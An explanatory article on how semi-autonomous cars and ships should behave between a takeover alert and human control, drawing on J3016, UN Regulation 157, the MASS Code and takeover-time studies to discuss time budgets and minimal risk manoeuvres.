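# Fallback manoeuvres between an alert and human takeover in semi-autonomous vehicles and vessels

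## The interval between an alert and human control

A semi-autonomous car or ship controls its own motion for part of a journey and relies on a person when its automation cannot handle a situation. The system then alerts a person, who needs time to notice the alert, work out what is happening and reach the controls. Meanwhile, the car keeps rolling, and the ship keeps steaming or drifting. The alert-to-takeover interval runs from the alert until the human has effective control. A fallback manoeuvre is a short motion, or the holding of a position, that the system carries out by itself during this interval. The human can override it with a command that takes priority over the automation.

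Engineers design every automated function for particular conditions, such as a type of road, a range of weather or a stretch of water. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). An alert can come when the vehicle or vessel reaches the edge of the ODD, when a component fails, or when the sensors detect a scene the designers did not anticipate.

### One timeline for a car and a harbour vessel

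For example, a driver may be reading on a motorway, with the car's automation engaged, when a radar sensor fails and the system can no longer reliably detect objects ahead. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a 2021 joint document by ISO and SAE International usually called J3016, describes nearly this case. The system issues a takeover request, an alert that asks a human to assume control. (UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and British law call it a transition demand.) The car keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. The driver looks up and takes the wheel, but needs a little longer to understand the traffic well enough to drive safely.

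Suppose a small ferry is crossing a harbour with nobody at the helm, and its camera picks up smoke from a moored boat close to the route. The collision-avoidance software can measure the distance to the boat but has no category for a fire. An alarm sounds in the remote operations centre, where people supervise or control vessels they are not aboard. The ferry backs off a little or holds its position. An operator studies the camera view and pushes a joystick, which overrides the automation at once. Some seconds later, the operator knows how the ferry is lying, what else is moving nearby and how the ferry responds to its thrusters. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reports a live harbour test of this sequence of alert, manoeuvre and joystick override, in which software named Semantic Lookout chose the manoeuvre.

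Both stories fit one timeline:

```
t0          t1          t2            t3            t4            tB
problem     alert       manoeuvre     first human   stable human  budget
detected    sent        begins        input         control       runs out
|-----------|-----------|-------------|-------------|-------------|
            |<----- takeover time --->|
            |<----- alert-to-takeover interval ---->|
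            |<------------------- time budget ------------------->|
```

Takeover time, t3 − t1, is how long the person takes from the alert to act on the controls. The time budget, tB − t1, is how long the system can keep the vehicle or vessel safe after the alert without human help. A design works if t4 comes before tB. Takeover time is easy to measure because it depends only on when a hand acts on the wheel or joystick, but comparing it with the budget leaves out the time from t3 to t4, when the person is already steering but does not yet know enough to steer well.

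The order of events is much the same on road and water, but the durations differ. Christensen and colleagues cite initial experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers seemed likely to take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. They also cite a survey on merchant ships that suggests takeovers there take minutes, partly because people must walk to the controls. A car at 120 km/h travels about 33 metres per second.

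Real cases can differ from the diagram. The manoeuvre may begin at the same time as the alert, so that t1 and t2 coincide. The alert may clear before anyone takes over. If the human never responds, t3 and t4 do not occur, and the manoeuvre still has to end somewhere tolerable. Sometimes the person notices the trouble before any alert, as in another J3016 example, where a tyre blows out and the driver feels it in the way the car handles.

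### Who watches, and who takes over

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Each level is defined by the roles that the designers intend for the human and the machine, regardless of what the human actually does. Three of the levels matter for the interval between an alert and human control.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, all the time | The driver, at once |
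| 3, conditional automation | The automated driving system | A person who is ready to respond to a takeover request |
| 4, high automation | The automated driving system | The automated driving system |

At Level 2 the driver is supposed to be supervising already, so the design need not provide any interval. A feature at this level or below may switch off when it fails and leave the driver to resume immediately. The interval becomes a design problem at Level 3, where the system performs the whole dynamic driving task (J3016's term for the real-time work of steering, braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them) and can continue for at least several seconds after a takeover request. The person need not watch the road but has to stay reachable. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a glossary entry that follows J3016, describes someone qualified and able to drive who is receptive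 both to requests from the system and to evident failures of the vehicle. At Level 4 the design does not rely on having such a person.

A Level 3 car may sometimes be able to pull over by itself, but it is not guaranteed to do so. SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), gives the example of a failure on a bridge without shoulders: a car that can reach the shoulder when there is one, but needs its driver when there is none, remains at Level 3.

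Three kinds of people may take over, and they differ in their access to the controls and their awareness of the situation. A driver in the seat can reach the controls and feel the vehicle move, but may have been distracted. Crew on board a ship know the vessel and can look out of a window, but may be some way from the bridge. A remote operator may already be at the controls, but depends entirely on screens and a radio link, and may in future supervise several vessels. The International Maritime Organization's MASS Code for autonomous cargo ships has applied on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026. Under the code, crew aboard and crew ashore should both be able to intervene or override, as Shipping Telegraph reported. If anyone is aboard, the master should be too, according to the Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO*.

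On the road, "remote operator" covers two jobs. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote driving, in which a person at a distance steers and brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person supplies advice or waypoints while the automation keeps driving. Only remote driving brings the timeline to t4, because a vehicle that receives advice is still under automatic control and still needs its own fallback.

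### Modes, motions and end conditions

When an autonomous ship leaves its permitted operating limits, it enters a fallback state, a degraded mode that its designers defined in advance. The fallback manoeuvre is the motion the ship performs in that state. According to Christensen and colleagues, the state begins after the alert, and the manoeuvre is a single short, pre-approved action that continues until the operator overrides it or the alert clears. The same fallback state may therefore involve backing away from a quay on one day and, on another, station-keeping, which means holding a fixed position, and often a fixed heading, against wind, waves and current.

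For road vehicles, a minimal risk manoeuvre is a fallback manoeuvre that aims to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped condition it should reach when its trip cannot continue. The newest UN rules, still in draft, use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified governments of these rules, a Regulation on automated driving systems provisionally numbered 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

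J3016 uses "fallback" in a wider sense that covers the human's response as well as the machine's. A driver who answers a takeover request at a crash scene and steers around the wreck has performed the fallback, even though the vehicle never reaches a minimal risk condition. J3016 uses a separate term, failure mitigation strategy, for a controlled stop in the vehicle's path after the driver of a Level 3 car has ignored the request for too long, or after a failure so severe that the automated driving system can no longer control the vehicle. J3016 assigns this stop to the vehicle and not to the automated driving system, but a car stopped in the middle lane is equally dangerous in either case.

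### Why a minimal risk condition may not be safe

The definition of a minimal risk condition requires a stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, but it sets no threshold for the risk that remains. Brettin and colleagues adopt a definition of a safe state that does set one, requiring that the system pose no unreasonable risk. "Minimal" is relative to the options left, so a car that has stopped just beyond a blind bend at night may be in the least risky condition available to it and still be in serious danger.

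The manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a stop can also be dangerous. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking deceleration and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that on their assumptions this fallback can be unsafe. This was a conceptual risk assessment, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often. Brettin and colleagues therefore would not call a stop a minimal risk manoeuvre if it takes no account of the surroundings, even though such a stop, like any other motion, may happen to end in a minimal risk condition.

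Under J3016, a Level 4 system may reach a minimal risk condition by stopping within its current path, even in a live traffic lane, depending on the failure and the circumstances. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to split this concept in two. The attainable condition is the best that the particular automated system can reach, given its own limits. The expected condition is the best that a working system could reach in the same vehicle on the same road.

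The best attainable condition can differ from the expected one. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver of any kind could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. The same holds when a blizzard blocks a narrow road. But if the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, even though the state of the vehicle and the road would have allowed a stop on the shoulder. The shoulder is then the expected condition, and the system has failed to reach it. That failure does not necessarily mean that the design was bad, although a lack of redundant sensors might.

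The logical argument for the split seems right. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the system achieves, every system that can stop achieves it, and the border between Levels 3 and 4 disappears. A drawback, acknowledged in the proposal, is that somebody has to decide which parts belong to the automated system and which to the rest of the vehicle, and the answer is not obvious for a brake actuator.

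According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed UN guidance, a fallback should end in a full stop with the parking brake on. The possible examples include stopping in lane, on a shoulder or in a parking spot. SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a proposal on what manufacturers must report, notes that the Regulation does not define an unsafe stop location. It also does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the minimal risk condition (MRC) in such a place. Judging a fallback by whether the vehicle achieved the MRC will therefore miss stops in unsafe locations.

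### Why a car can usually wait and a ship often cannot

Despite these objections, a stopped car has the advantage of staying in place, because the parking brake holds it without power, sensors or computation. If it has stopped somewhere acceptably safe, the time budget for takeover becomes very long, and a late response from the driver does little harm.

A ship cannot brake to a stop and stay there as a road vehicle can. If it cuts its engines, it carries on for some distance and then drifts with the wind and current. A one-knot current moves a drifting vessel about 60 metres in two minutes, which may be all the room there is in a harbour. A ship that relies on its rudder also steers worse as it slows down. Station-keeping is the closest equivalent to parking, but it can fail while the ship waits, because it needs continuous thrust, a reliable position and enough power to match the weather.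 The fault that caused the alert may have already removed one of these. Anchoring needs suitable depth and ground. Even a ship that holds position perfectly may be in a fairway where others expect it to move, or downwind of a fire. The difference from a parked vehicle is smaller for a small, well-equipped ferry in calm water, which can wait quite comfortably.

### What the interval demands of a manoeuvre

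Christensen and colleagues used a draft of the MASS Code to define a fallback manoeuvre that is short, is approved in advance, can be overridden and cannot change the voyage plan. Their requirements also work for cars if they are broadened somewhat.

- The manoeuvre must be short. The system has just met something it cannot handle, and its picture of the surroundings deserves less trust the further ahead it plans. The manoeuvre should bridge the gap to human control without turning into a new journey. On a ship the route remains the one that the person in charge approved.
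- It must be available without human help, including help over a radio link. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that calls a remote operator because roadworks lie outside its ODD, and then loses the connection halfway through. The operator can no longer steer, and the automation is somewhere it was never designed to drive. Their remedy is to permit remote operation only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. A designer can also have the system keep a fail-safe trajectory ready, a precomputed path to a safe end state that it can follow if it finds no better plan in time.
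- Other people must be able to read it. A following driver needs to see early that the car is slowing, and a skipper cannot choose a side on which to pass a vessel that keeps changing its heading. The person who is about to take over has to read it too.
- The human must be able to override it at any moment. The draft Code that Christensen and colleagues quote asks for navigation automation that will "allow for control to be taken immediately". A manoeuvre that works only if it runs to completion does not qualify.
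- It must leave the human a situation that can be recovered. At t3 the person has hands on the controls and half a picture. Handing over a car midway through a lane change, or a ferry that is closing on a quay with way on, uses up the margin that the manoeuvre was meant to preserve.

The demand for an override has an exception on the road. J3016 lets the designers of a Level 4 or 5 vehicle prevent occupants from taking over during the fallback if that lowers the risk of a crash. A passenger who wakes and grabs the wheel while the car is crossing to the shoulder may well increase that risk. A design that relies on a human to complete the fallback, as at Level 3 or in a remote operations centre, cannot lock that human out.

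## Setting the time budget: how long people take to regain control

A time budget has to be long enough for people who regain control slowly, as well as for the average person. Researchers have timed thousands of takeovers in cars but very few on ships. Most published times end at the first movement of the wheel or pedals (t3 on the timeline), before the person has stable control (t4).

### What "takeover time" measures

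An alerted driver reacts by looking up or reaching for the wheel, then makes a first control input. The driver's awareness of the situation builds both before and after that input. Psychologists usually divide this awareness into perceiving what is nearby, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in conditionally automated cars and found that researchers use the terms for these intervals inconsistently. Liang and colleagues measure up to the driver's first conscious input, which experimenters commonly detect as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. They reject hands on the wheel as an endpoint. Two experiments they cite found that drivers take about the same time to get into position in different scenarios,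 perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

Awareness takes longer to measure and to acquire. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a British simulator study, summarises earlier work. Lu and colleagues showed people videos of traffic on a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the layout. Participants needed between 7 and 20 seconds of viewing to place the cars, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' speeds relative to their own. Merat and colleagues found that drivers took about 40 seconds to stabilise their control fully after automation.

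| Stage | What the researchers observed | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| First reaction | Attention moves from a film on a dashboard tablet to the road (Du and colleagues) | Under 2 s |
| First control input (t3) | Steering, braking or a button press, in experiments reviewed in 2019 | Mean 2.7 s |
| Awareness: perception | People reproduce a traffic layout (Lu and colleagues) | 7–20 s |
| Awareness: relative speeds | People judge how fast other cars are moving (Lu and colleagues) | 20 s or more |
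| Stable control (t4) | Driving settles after automation ends (Merat and colleagues) | About 40 s |

These results come from different people doing different tasks, so subtracting one row from another does not give the length of a stage. Someone watching a video also starts with no knowledge of the road, while a driver may have glanced up a moment before the alert. Even so, the gap between about 3 seconds and 20 or 40 seconds is too large to be explained by differences in method alone.

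### How quickly drivers touch the controls

The usual baseline for t3 is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies that collected 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Only five of the studies used a real car. The longest average came from an experiment by Politis and colleagues that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so those drivers probably took longer than they needed to.

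In more recent work, Liang and colleagues conclude that no single takeover time fits all situations. They contrast the 2019 figure with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with each manufacturer's average between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Real cars and simulators can therefore give quite different results, although the difference may be due as much to who was driving as to the setting.

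The British study is useful because its participants did ordinary things and nobody told them to hurry. The Department for Transport commissioned it to find out what a "user-in-charge", the British legal term for the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car, can safely do before a transition demand. The study recruited 97 people for simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, and each person made eight drives. The car drove itself for two to four minutes and then issued a takeover request, either at 68 mph because roadworks lay ahead or at 37 mph because congestion was clearing. Participants had up to 30 seconds to respond and were told to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe.

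| Activity before the request | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Mean takeover time, UCL |
|---|---|---|
| None, congestion | 3.24 s | 3.08 s |
| None, roadworks | 3.58 s | 3.12 s |
| Drinking water | 3.87 s | 3.11 s |
| Pretending to eat popcorn | 4.59 s | 4.02 s |
| Watching a film on a mounted phone | 4.57 s | 4.28 s |
| Reading a magazine | 4.50 s | 4.33 s |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.67 s | 4.43 s |
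| Playing Tetris on a handheld phone | 5.25 s | 4.58 s |

The two columns measure slightly different things. UCL timed participants until they used the wheel or pedals, while Loughborough timed them until they said "Ready to drive", after which a researcher handed over control. The Loughborough results also cover only 24 people, because some data were lost and some participants did not follow the procedure.

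Individual times ranged from 0.70 seconds, after drinking water, to 24.40 seconds, after reading a magazine. Some participants at both sites took more than 10 seconds, and a few took as long as 15 seconds even when they had been doing nothing. The Department for Transport suggests that some of the slow participants were being careful, putting things away and looking around before they took control. At UCL, some people were delayed because they stopped to put the lid back on a pen.

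Eye tracking in the same experiment showed that, after the takeover, participants looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and hardly used their mirrors. About 17% of the UCL participants and 10% of those at Loughborough never reached the speed that the situation called for. Those who slowed down for the roadworks took 14 to 19 seconds on average at UCL and 3 to 5 seconds at Loughborough. This difference is hard to attribute to awareness, because UCL participants took 18.9 seconds even when they had no activity to put down. Some UCL participants complained about the feel of the simulator's steering wheel, and the two sites used different handover procedures. The study therefore provides good evidence on t3 but only weak evidence on t4.

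### Secondary tasks, urgency and drowsiness

People take longer to regain control when they are holding something than when they are only looking at something. In direct comparisons, Zhang and colleagues found that a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the mean takeover time, while a hands-free visual task added only 0.29 seconds. The British results agree fairly well, with Tetris on a handheld phone adding between 1.5 and 2 seconds compared with doing nothing.

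Phones delay the takeover and also distract drivers after it. At UCL, only 12% of participants who had been playing Tetris, and 16% of those watching a film, stopped completely and put the activity away when they took over. With magazines, the figure was above 90% at both sites. Many players could not switch the game off, so the music continued while they drove, and they glanced back at the phone or tried again to silence it. A driver who takes over in four seconds with a game still running has poor control despite the good takeover time. An earlier experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, which the Department for Transport cites, also found problems after the takeover. Secondary tasks did not significantly delay the return of hands to the wheel, but drivers who had been reading or watching videos then strayed further from the centre of the lane.

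Urgency shortens takeover times. Zhang and colleagues report average times of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations (mostly those with a collision 8 seconds away or less), 3.03 seconds at medium urgency and 3.95 seconds at low urgency. In experiments that varied the time budget itself, drivers with the larger budget took 1.35 seconds longer. Takeover times therefore depend partly on the budget used in the experiment, and a designer who plans to give drivers 15 seconds cannot rely on data from drivers who had 5. The sound procedure is to choose a provisional budget, measure takeovers under it, and revise it if too many people are late.

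Drowsy drivers are probably among the slowest to regain control, but the evidence on them is thin. Zhang and colleagues found that having closed eyes before the request added 1.19 seconds compared with being alert and unoccupied, but five or fewer studies made that comparison. They could not analyse drowsiness itself because most papers did not record it, and closing the eyes on an experimenter's instruction is quite different from falling asleep on a long journey.

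Banning other activities might not prevent drowsiness. Miller and colleagues, as cited by the Department for Transport, saw signs of drowsiness in 27% of people who supervised an automated drive and in only 6% of those who watched videos or read. The British study did not confirm that activities keep people alert, and its measurements of pupil size, if anything, suggested the opposite. Its automated drives lasted four minutes at most, so it could not test what happens after an hour. These data are not enough to set a defensible time budget for a sleeping driver, and a design should assume that such a driver may not respond.

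Participants in these experiments probably regain control faster than future owners will, for several reasons. In the 2019 data, people were 1.00 second quicker on their second takeover than on their first. Laboratory participants know that a request is coming, and in the British study they practised first and then received eight requests. A driver who has received only two requests in a year has no such practice. The British study also excluded anyone who wore glasses, including people who would have had to change from reading glasses to distance glasses before driving. Takeover time also depends on the type of alert. Adding sound or vibration to a purely visual request saved about 1.4 seconds, though again in only a few studies.

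### Why the budget must rest on a high percentile

Takeover times are right-skewed, which means most people respond within a few seconds and a minority take much longer. Liang and colleagues warn that a budget based on the mean endangers slower drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the 2019 team, note in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their data were averages, that individuals could have taken much longer, and that "collisions are outliers" in the distribution.

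An illustrative calculation shows how much the tail matters. Assume that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, so that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median m of 3 seconds and a spread σ of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. The time by which a share p of drivers has acted is

t(p) = m × exp(σ × z(p)),

where z(p) is the matching point on the standard bell curve, for example 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%.

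| Share of drivers who have acted | Time after the alert (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 s |
| 95% | 8.0 s |
| 99% | 12.1 s |
| 99.9% | 19.2 s |

In this distribution, 2.2% of takeovers last longer than the 10-second budget, although the mean is only 3.6 seconds. In a fleet that issues 1,000 takeover requests a day, 22 drivers a day would still not have touched the controls after 10 seconds. An engineer who fitted a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would estimate the share at 0.3%, which is too low by a factor of more than six.

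Raising the median takeover time from 3 to 4 seconds, roughly the effect a handheld phone might have, nearly triples the share of people who take more than 10 seconds, from 2.2% to 6.3%. Across experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean takeover time also had a larger standard deviation (a correlation of 0.82). Takeover times are therefore less predictable in slower conditions, so adding a fixed second to the budget for a distracting activity will not be enough.

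The lognormal curve is an assumption. It fitted the 2019 data better than a symmetrical curve did, but those data were experiment averages, not individual times. The British results often had two or three separate peaks, which no simple curve reproduces. Measuring the tail directly takes many people. A random sample needs 299 people for a researcher to be 95% confident that the slowest person in it is at least as slow as the 99th percentile. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis had about 20.

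A percentile also doesn't show whether the same people are slow each time. In the UCL data on mounted phones, the long times tended to come from participants who were also slow after other activities. If that holds generally, a failure rate of 2% across all drivers would mean that a few are often late and most almost never are. A car could therefore have an acceptable average failure rate across the fleet and still be unsuitable for some of its owners.

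### From a takeover time to a time budget

Experimenters have usually tested a few fixed time budgets and recommended the one that worked best. In the examples Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, though Gold and colleagues found that drivers' awareness was still low at that point. The recommendations differ partly because researchers defined success differently. One team looked for a safe and efficient takeover and accepted 10 seconds, while another asked elderly drivers, who preferred 45 seconds to 15.

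Liang and colleagues propose to build the budget from two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is the time between the first input and the system's limit. The recommended budgets give an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A separate experiment with buffers of 3 to 6 seconds found that 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that met its target for collisions.

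An average budget of about 8.7 seconds may suit an average driver, but for slower drivers the buffer has to cover both the period from t3 to t4 and their delay beyond the mean. In the illustrative distribution above, one driver in a hundred makes no input until 3.4 seconds after the whole 8.7 seconds have run out. Adding the buffer to a high percentile of the takeover time would be safer. It would be better still to measure the whole interval from t1 to t4 for each participant and take a high percentile of that. Adding separate percentiles for the two parts of the interval can mislead, because the parts may be related. For example, a driver who grabs the wheel early while still holding a phone may need longer afterwards to gain stable control.

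Liang and colleagues hypothesise that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, then slowly get worse because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. This curve still needs to be measured. This objection to long budgets also depends on how the budget is defined. Most takeover research defines it as the time until the car would reach a hazard or another limit if it kept the same speed and lane. The budget as defined here can be longer, because the car can slow down. A car can issue an urgent request and still be able to operate safely without the driver for a minute. This extra time need not make the driver complacent, provided that the alert does not reveal it.

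### Crews and remote operators

At sea, how long a person takes to regain control depends mostly on where they are when the alert sounds. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues studied this delay indirectly in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) by treating an ordinary merchant ship as if it were autonomous. The captain leaves a watch officer in charge, as a future crew might leave software in charge, and comes to the bridge when called. In an online questionnaire, 47 master mariners estimated how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions.

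The average estimate was 2.9 minutes for emergencies and 6.1 minutes for routine calls, and the longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes. The correlation with experience was close to zero. Part of the difference from cars arises because these times run until the captain is ready to decide, a later stage of takeover than a driver's first touch of the steering wheel. Most of the difference is real, since the captain may have been asleep several decks below.

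The survey also asked how much time had been available. In their most recent emergency, the captains took about 3.2 minutes and had 10.3 available; in their most stressful one, they took 3.1 and had 8.1. The average margin was ample, but a captain who needs the full 10 minutes in an emergency would have been too late in a typical stressful case. Captains seem to hurry to the bridge at about the same speed whatever the cause, and to learn how urgent it is only when they arrive.

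All these times are recollections and may be inaccurate. The respondents were volunteers recruited through companies and seafarers' associations, and only 37 answered every question. Captains called by a colleague also had the advantage of a handover from the watch officer, which an autonomous ship would not provide. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 rated this handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective. A crew member relying on alarms alone may need more time.

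Wróbel and colleagues quote earlier work suggesting that a remote operator who is already in the control room needs about 20 seconds or more to regain control, which is in line with the inland-vessel experiments that Christensen and colleagues cite. This is the best available starting point for a remotely supervised ferry, but it is a rough value, not a 99th percentile.

If one operator supervises several vessels, the second to raise an alert may have to wait. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to gain control of a vessel and another two minutes to bring it out of trouble. If a second vessel raises an alert just after the first, it waits 140 seconds before the operator turns to it, and 160 seconds before it is under control. The time budget for each vessel therefore depends on how often alerts coincide, and bad weather or a failed network can trigger several at once.

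At 10 knots, a ship that simply continues on its course covers these distances before a person is in control:

| Time to regain control | Distance at 10 knots |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 103 m |
| 160 seconds | 820 m |
| 5 minutes | 1.5 km |
| 10 minutes | 3.1 km |

In open water, it may be acceptable for a vessel to travel 1.5 km before a human takes control, but in a harbour even 103 m can be too far. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency. A container ship travelling at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km) in that time.

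For ships, the requirement can be that the response deadline, the latest moment by which the ship needs a human in control, is always further away than the operator's maximum response time. The time left before the deadline depends on the surroundings and shrinks as the ship approaches land or traffic. Human delay has no natural upper limit, so statistics alone cannot establish the maximum response time. The company that runs the ship has to make the maximum credible, for instance by requiring the operator to stay at the desk or by having a second person on call. Before the time left falls below the maximum, the ship should call someone or slow down to gain time.

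### Is a fixed ten seconds enough?

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars with automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a transition demand before the car starts to stop by itself. Since before such cars went on sale, people have disputed whether this is long enough. When the British government consulted on the rules in 2021, many respondents doubted that a driver absorbed in something else could respond in time.

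The case for a 10-second budget is that it exceeds nearly every recorded average takeover time. It is more than twice most of the means in the British study, where most participants took over within 10 seconds although nobody had told them of any limit. In an earlier survey of 17 studies, Walch and colleagues also considered 10 seconds adequate, though they noted that the driver's state and the circumstances matter.

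However, the Department for Transport concludes that the variation among its participants raises concerns about the 10-second period. A short limit might also favour drivers who rush, because those who put the magazine away and look around first are the most likely to exceed it. And if drivers need 20 seconds to judge the speeds of other cars, many of those who respond within the limit do so without knowing enough about the traffic around them.

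Defenders of the 10-second rule can reply that a late response should not in itself cause a crash. If nobody responds in time, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre and comes to a stop, so it has to remain safe for longer than 10 seconds. A late driver therefore finds a car that is slowing down under control, and the 2.2% in the illustrative calculation is a share of late drivers, not of crashes. The argument is sound, but it depends on how safe the stop is. Where the car can stop only in a live lane beyond a bend, each late response exposes the occupants to danger, and the share of late drivers becomes important to safety.

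The reply also leaves out drivers who respond quickly but badly. A driver who seizes the wheel after 4 seconds, with a game still playing and no glance at the mirrors, ends the automation and loses the protection of an automatic stop. Lengthening the limit to 15 or 20 seconds wouldn't help that driver. It would help drivers who are slow because they are careful, but the car would have to drive for longer in conditions it may not handle well.

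Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed limit with one that adapts to the driver and the traffic. This is attractive because a driver with both hands full needs longer than one who is watching the road. But the car would have to predict takeover times as it drives, and methods for estimating a driver's mental state are still at an early stage. Errors would do the most harm with people who are unusually slow to take over, about whom there is the least data. A prediction could reasonably lengthen the budget or bring the alert forward, but letting it shorten the budget below a fixed minimum would be risky.

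Ten seconds is therefore defensible as the minimum wait before a car begins to stop for an unresponsive driver, but the evidence does not support it as an estimate of how long people need to regain control. Designers should assume that some drivers will need 20 seconds or more and that some will never respond, and make sure the car can remain safe in both cases.

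## Road vehicles: the required sequence from takeover request to standstill

The 10-second wait is one step in a sequence that starts with the event that triggers a takeover request and ends with a stationary car and flashing hazard lights. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), in the amended version that took effect on 4 January 2023, sets out this sequence for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. Drivers may activate these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. Once active, the system has to manage failures as well as traffic.

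### What triggers a request

A planned event is one known in advance, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway. The system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. Unplanned events are likely to happen at some point, but their location isn't known in advance. Examples are roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. The system must issue the request as soon as it detects such an event. The same applies to any failure that prevents the system from meeting the Regulation, such as the loss of the radar sensor in the opening example.

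Drivers can also trigger a takeover request by leaving the seat for more than a second, unfastening the seat belt, switching on an indicator or pressing a pedal beyond a set threshold.

The system must also keep checking that the driver is available. At least two permitted signs, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car must give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable reaction from the driver, the system must issue a takeover request.

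These limits add up. As an illustration, suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after the last confirmation. In the slowest case the Regulation allows before the request, the warning starts after 30 seconds and the request after 45. If the car then waits 10 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops 64 seconds and about 2.1 km after the driver fell asleep. On a clear road with a healthy system this may do no harm, because the car is still driving normally for most of that time. But if a sensor fails during that minute, the request goes to a sleeping driver, and the car has to reach a safe stop without help.

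### From the request to standstill

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual signal, with sound or vibration; suspend films and games on its own displays |
| By 4 s | Escalate the warning and add vibration, unless the car is stationary |
| Until the driver takes over or the manoeuvre starts | Keep driving; it may slow down |
| 10 s at the earliest | Start the minimal risk manoeuvre and the hazard lights |
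| 13 s at the earliest, with exceptions | Begin a lane change, if one is needed and the car is capable of it |
| Standstill | Switch the system off; keep the hazard lights on |

Between the request and the manoeuvre, the car may slow down but must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something blocks the lane. At low speed, a brief jolt of the brakes to rouse the driver is also allowed to bring the car to a halt. The system also has to control equipment that the driver will need, such as the lights, wipers and demisters. The rule on displays applies only to those built into the car, so it does not cover the use of a handheld phone, which delayed people most in the British experiments.

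The Regulation sets an earliest start time for the minimal risk manoeuvre but no general latest start time. A manufacturer could therefore give drivers 15 or 20 seconds to take over without breaking the 10-second rule, as long as the system could keep the car safe and, for a planned event, still stop in time.

During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for very short periods as a physical warning to the driver, or after a severe failure. The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts and pause during a lane change, when the car uses its indicators instead. The driver can take control at any point until the car stops.

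The car must stop where the system can best reduce the risk under the circumstances. The Regulation lists a hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the area beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's current lane as possible places. A stop in a live lane can therefore comply, but whether it is wise depends on the road and traffic.

After the stop, the car may not move off again without manual input, and the hazard lights stay on until someone switches them off. The driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

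### Severe failures and imminent collisions

If a severe failure occurs, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds. A severe vehicle failure is one that would also affect a human driver, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A severe failure of the automated system is a very rare fault in an essential part, such as an electronic control unit, that prevents the system from operating safely. Manufacturers must declare which failures lead to an immediate manoeuvre.

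A single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. The car with the failed radar must therefore be able to drive for at least another 10 seconds with what still works. A car designed to depend on one radar to detect everything ahead could not do this safely.

The Regulation has separate rules for emergency manoeuvres, which apply when the car is about to hit something and braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it. The system may then use the full braking force or steer around the obstacle. It may cross a lane marking only if it has enough information about the surrounding traffic and the move is at least as safe as braking.

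After an emergency manoeuvre the system continues to operate, and a car that braked to a halt may drive off again by itself, whereas a minimal risk manoeuvre ends the automated trip. If the driver tries to switch the system off during an emergency manoeuvre, but not during a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car may delay deactivation until the risk of collision has gone. This is a narrow exception to the principle that a human can override the automation at any moment.

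### How far the car travels if nobody responds
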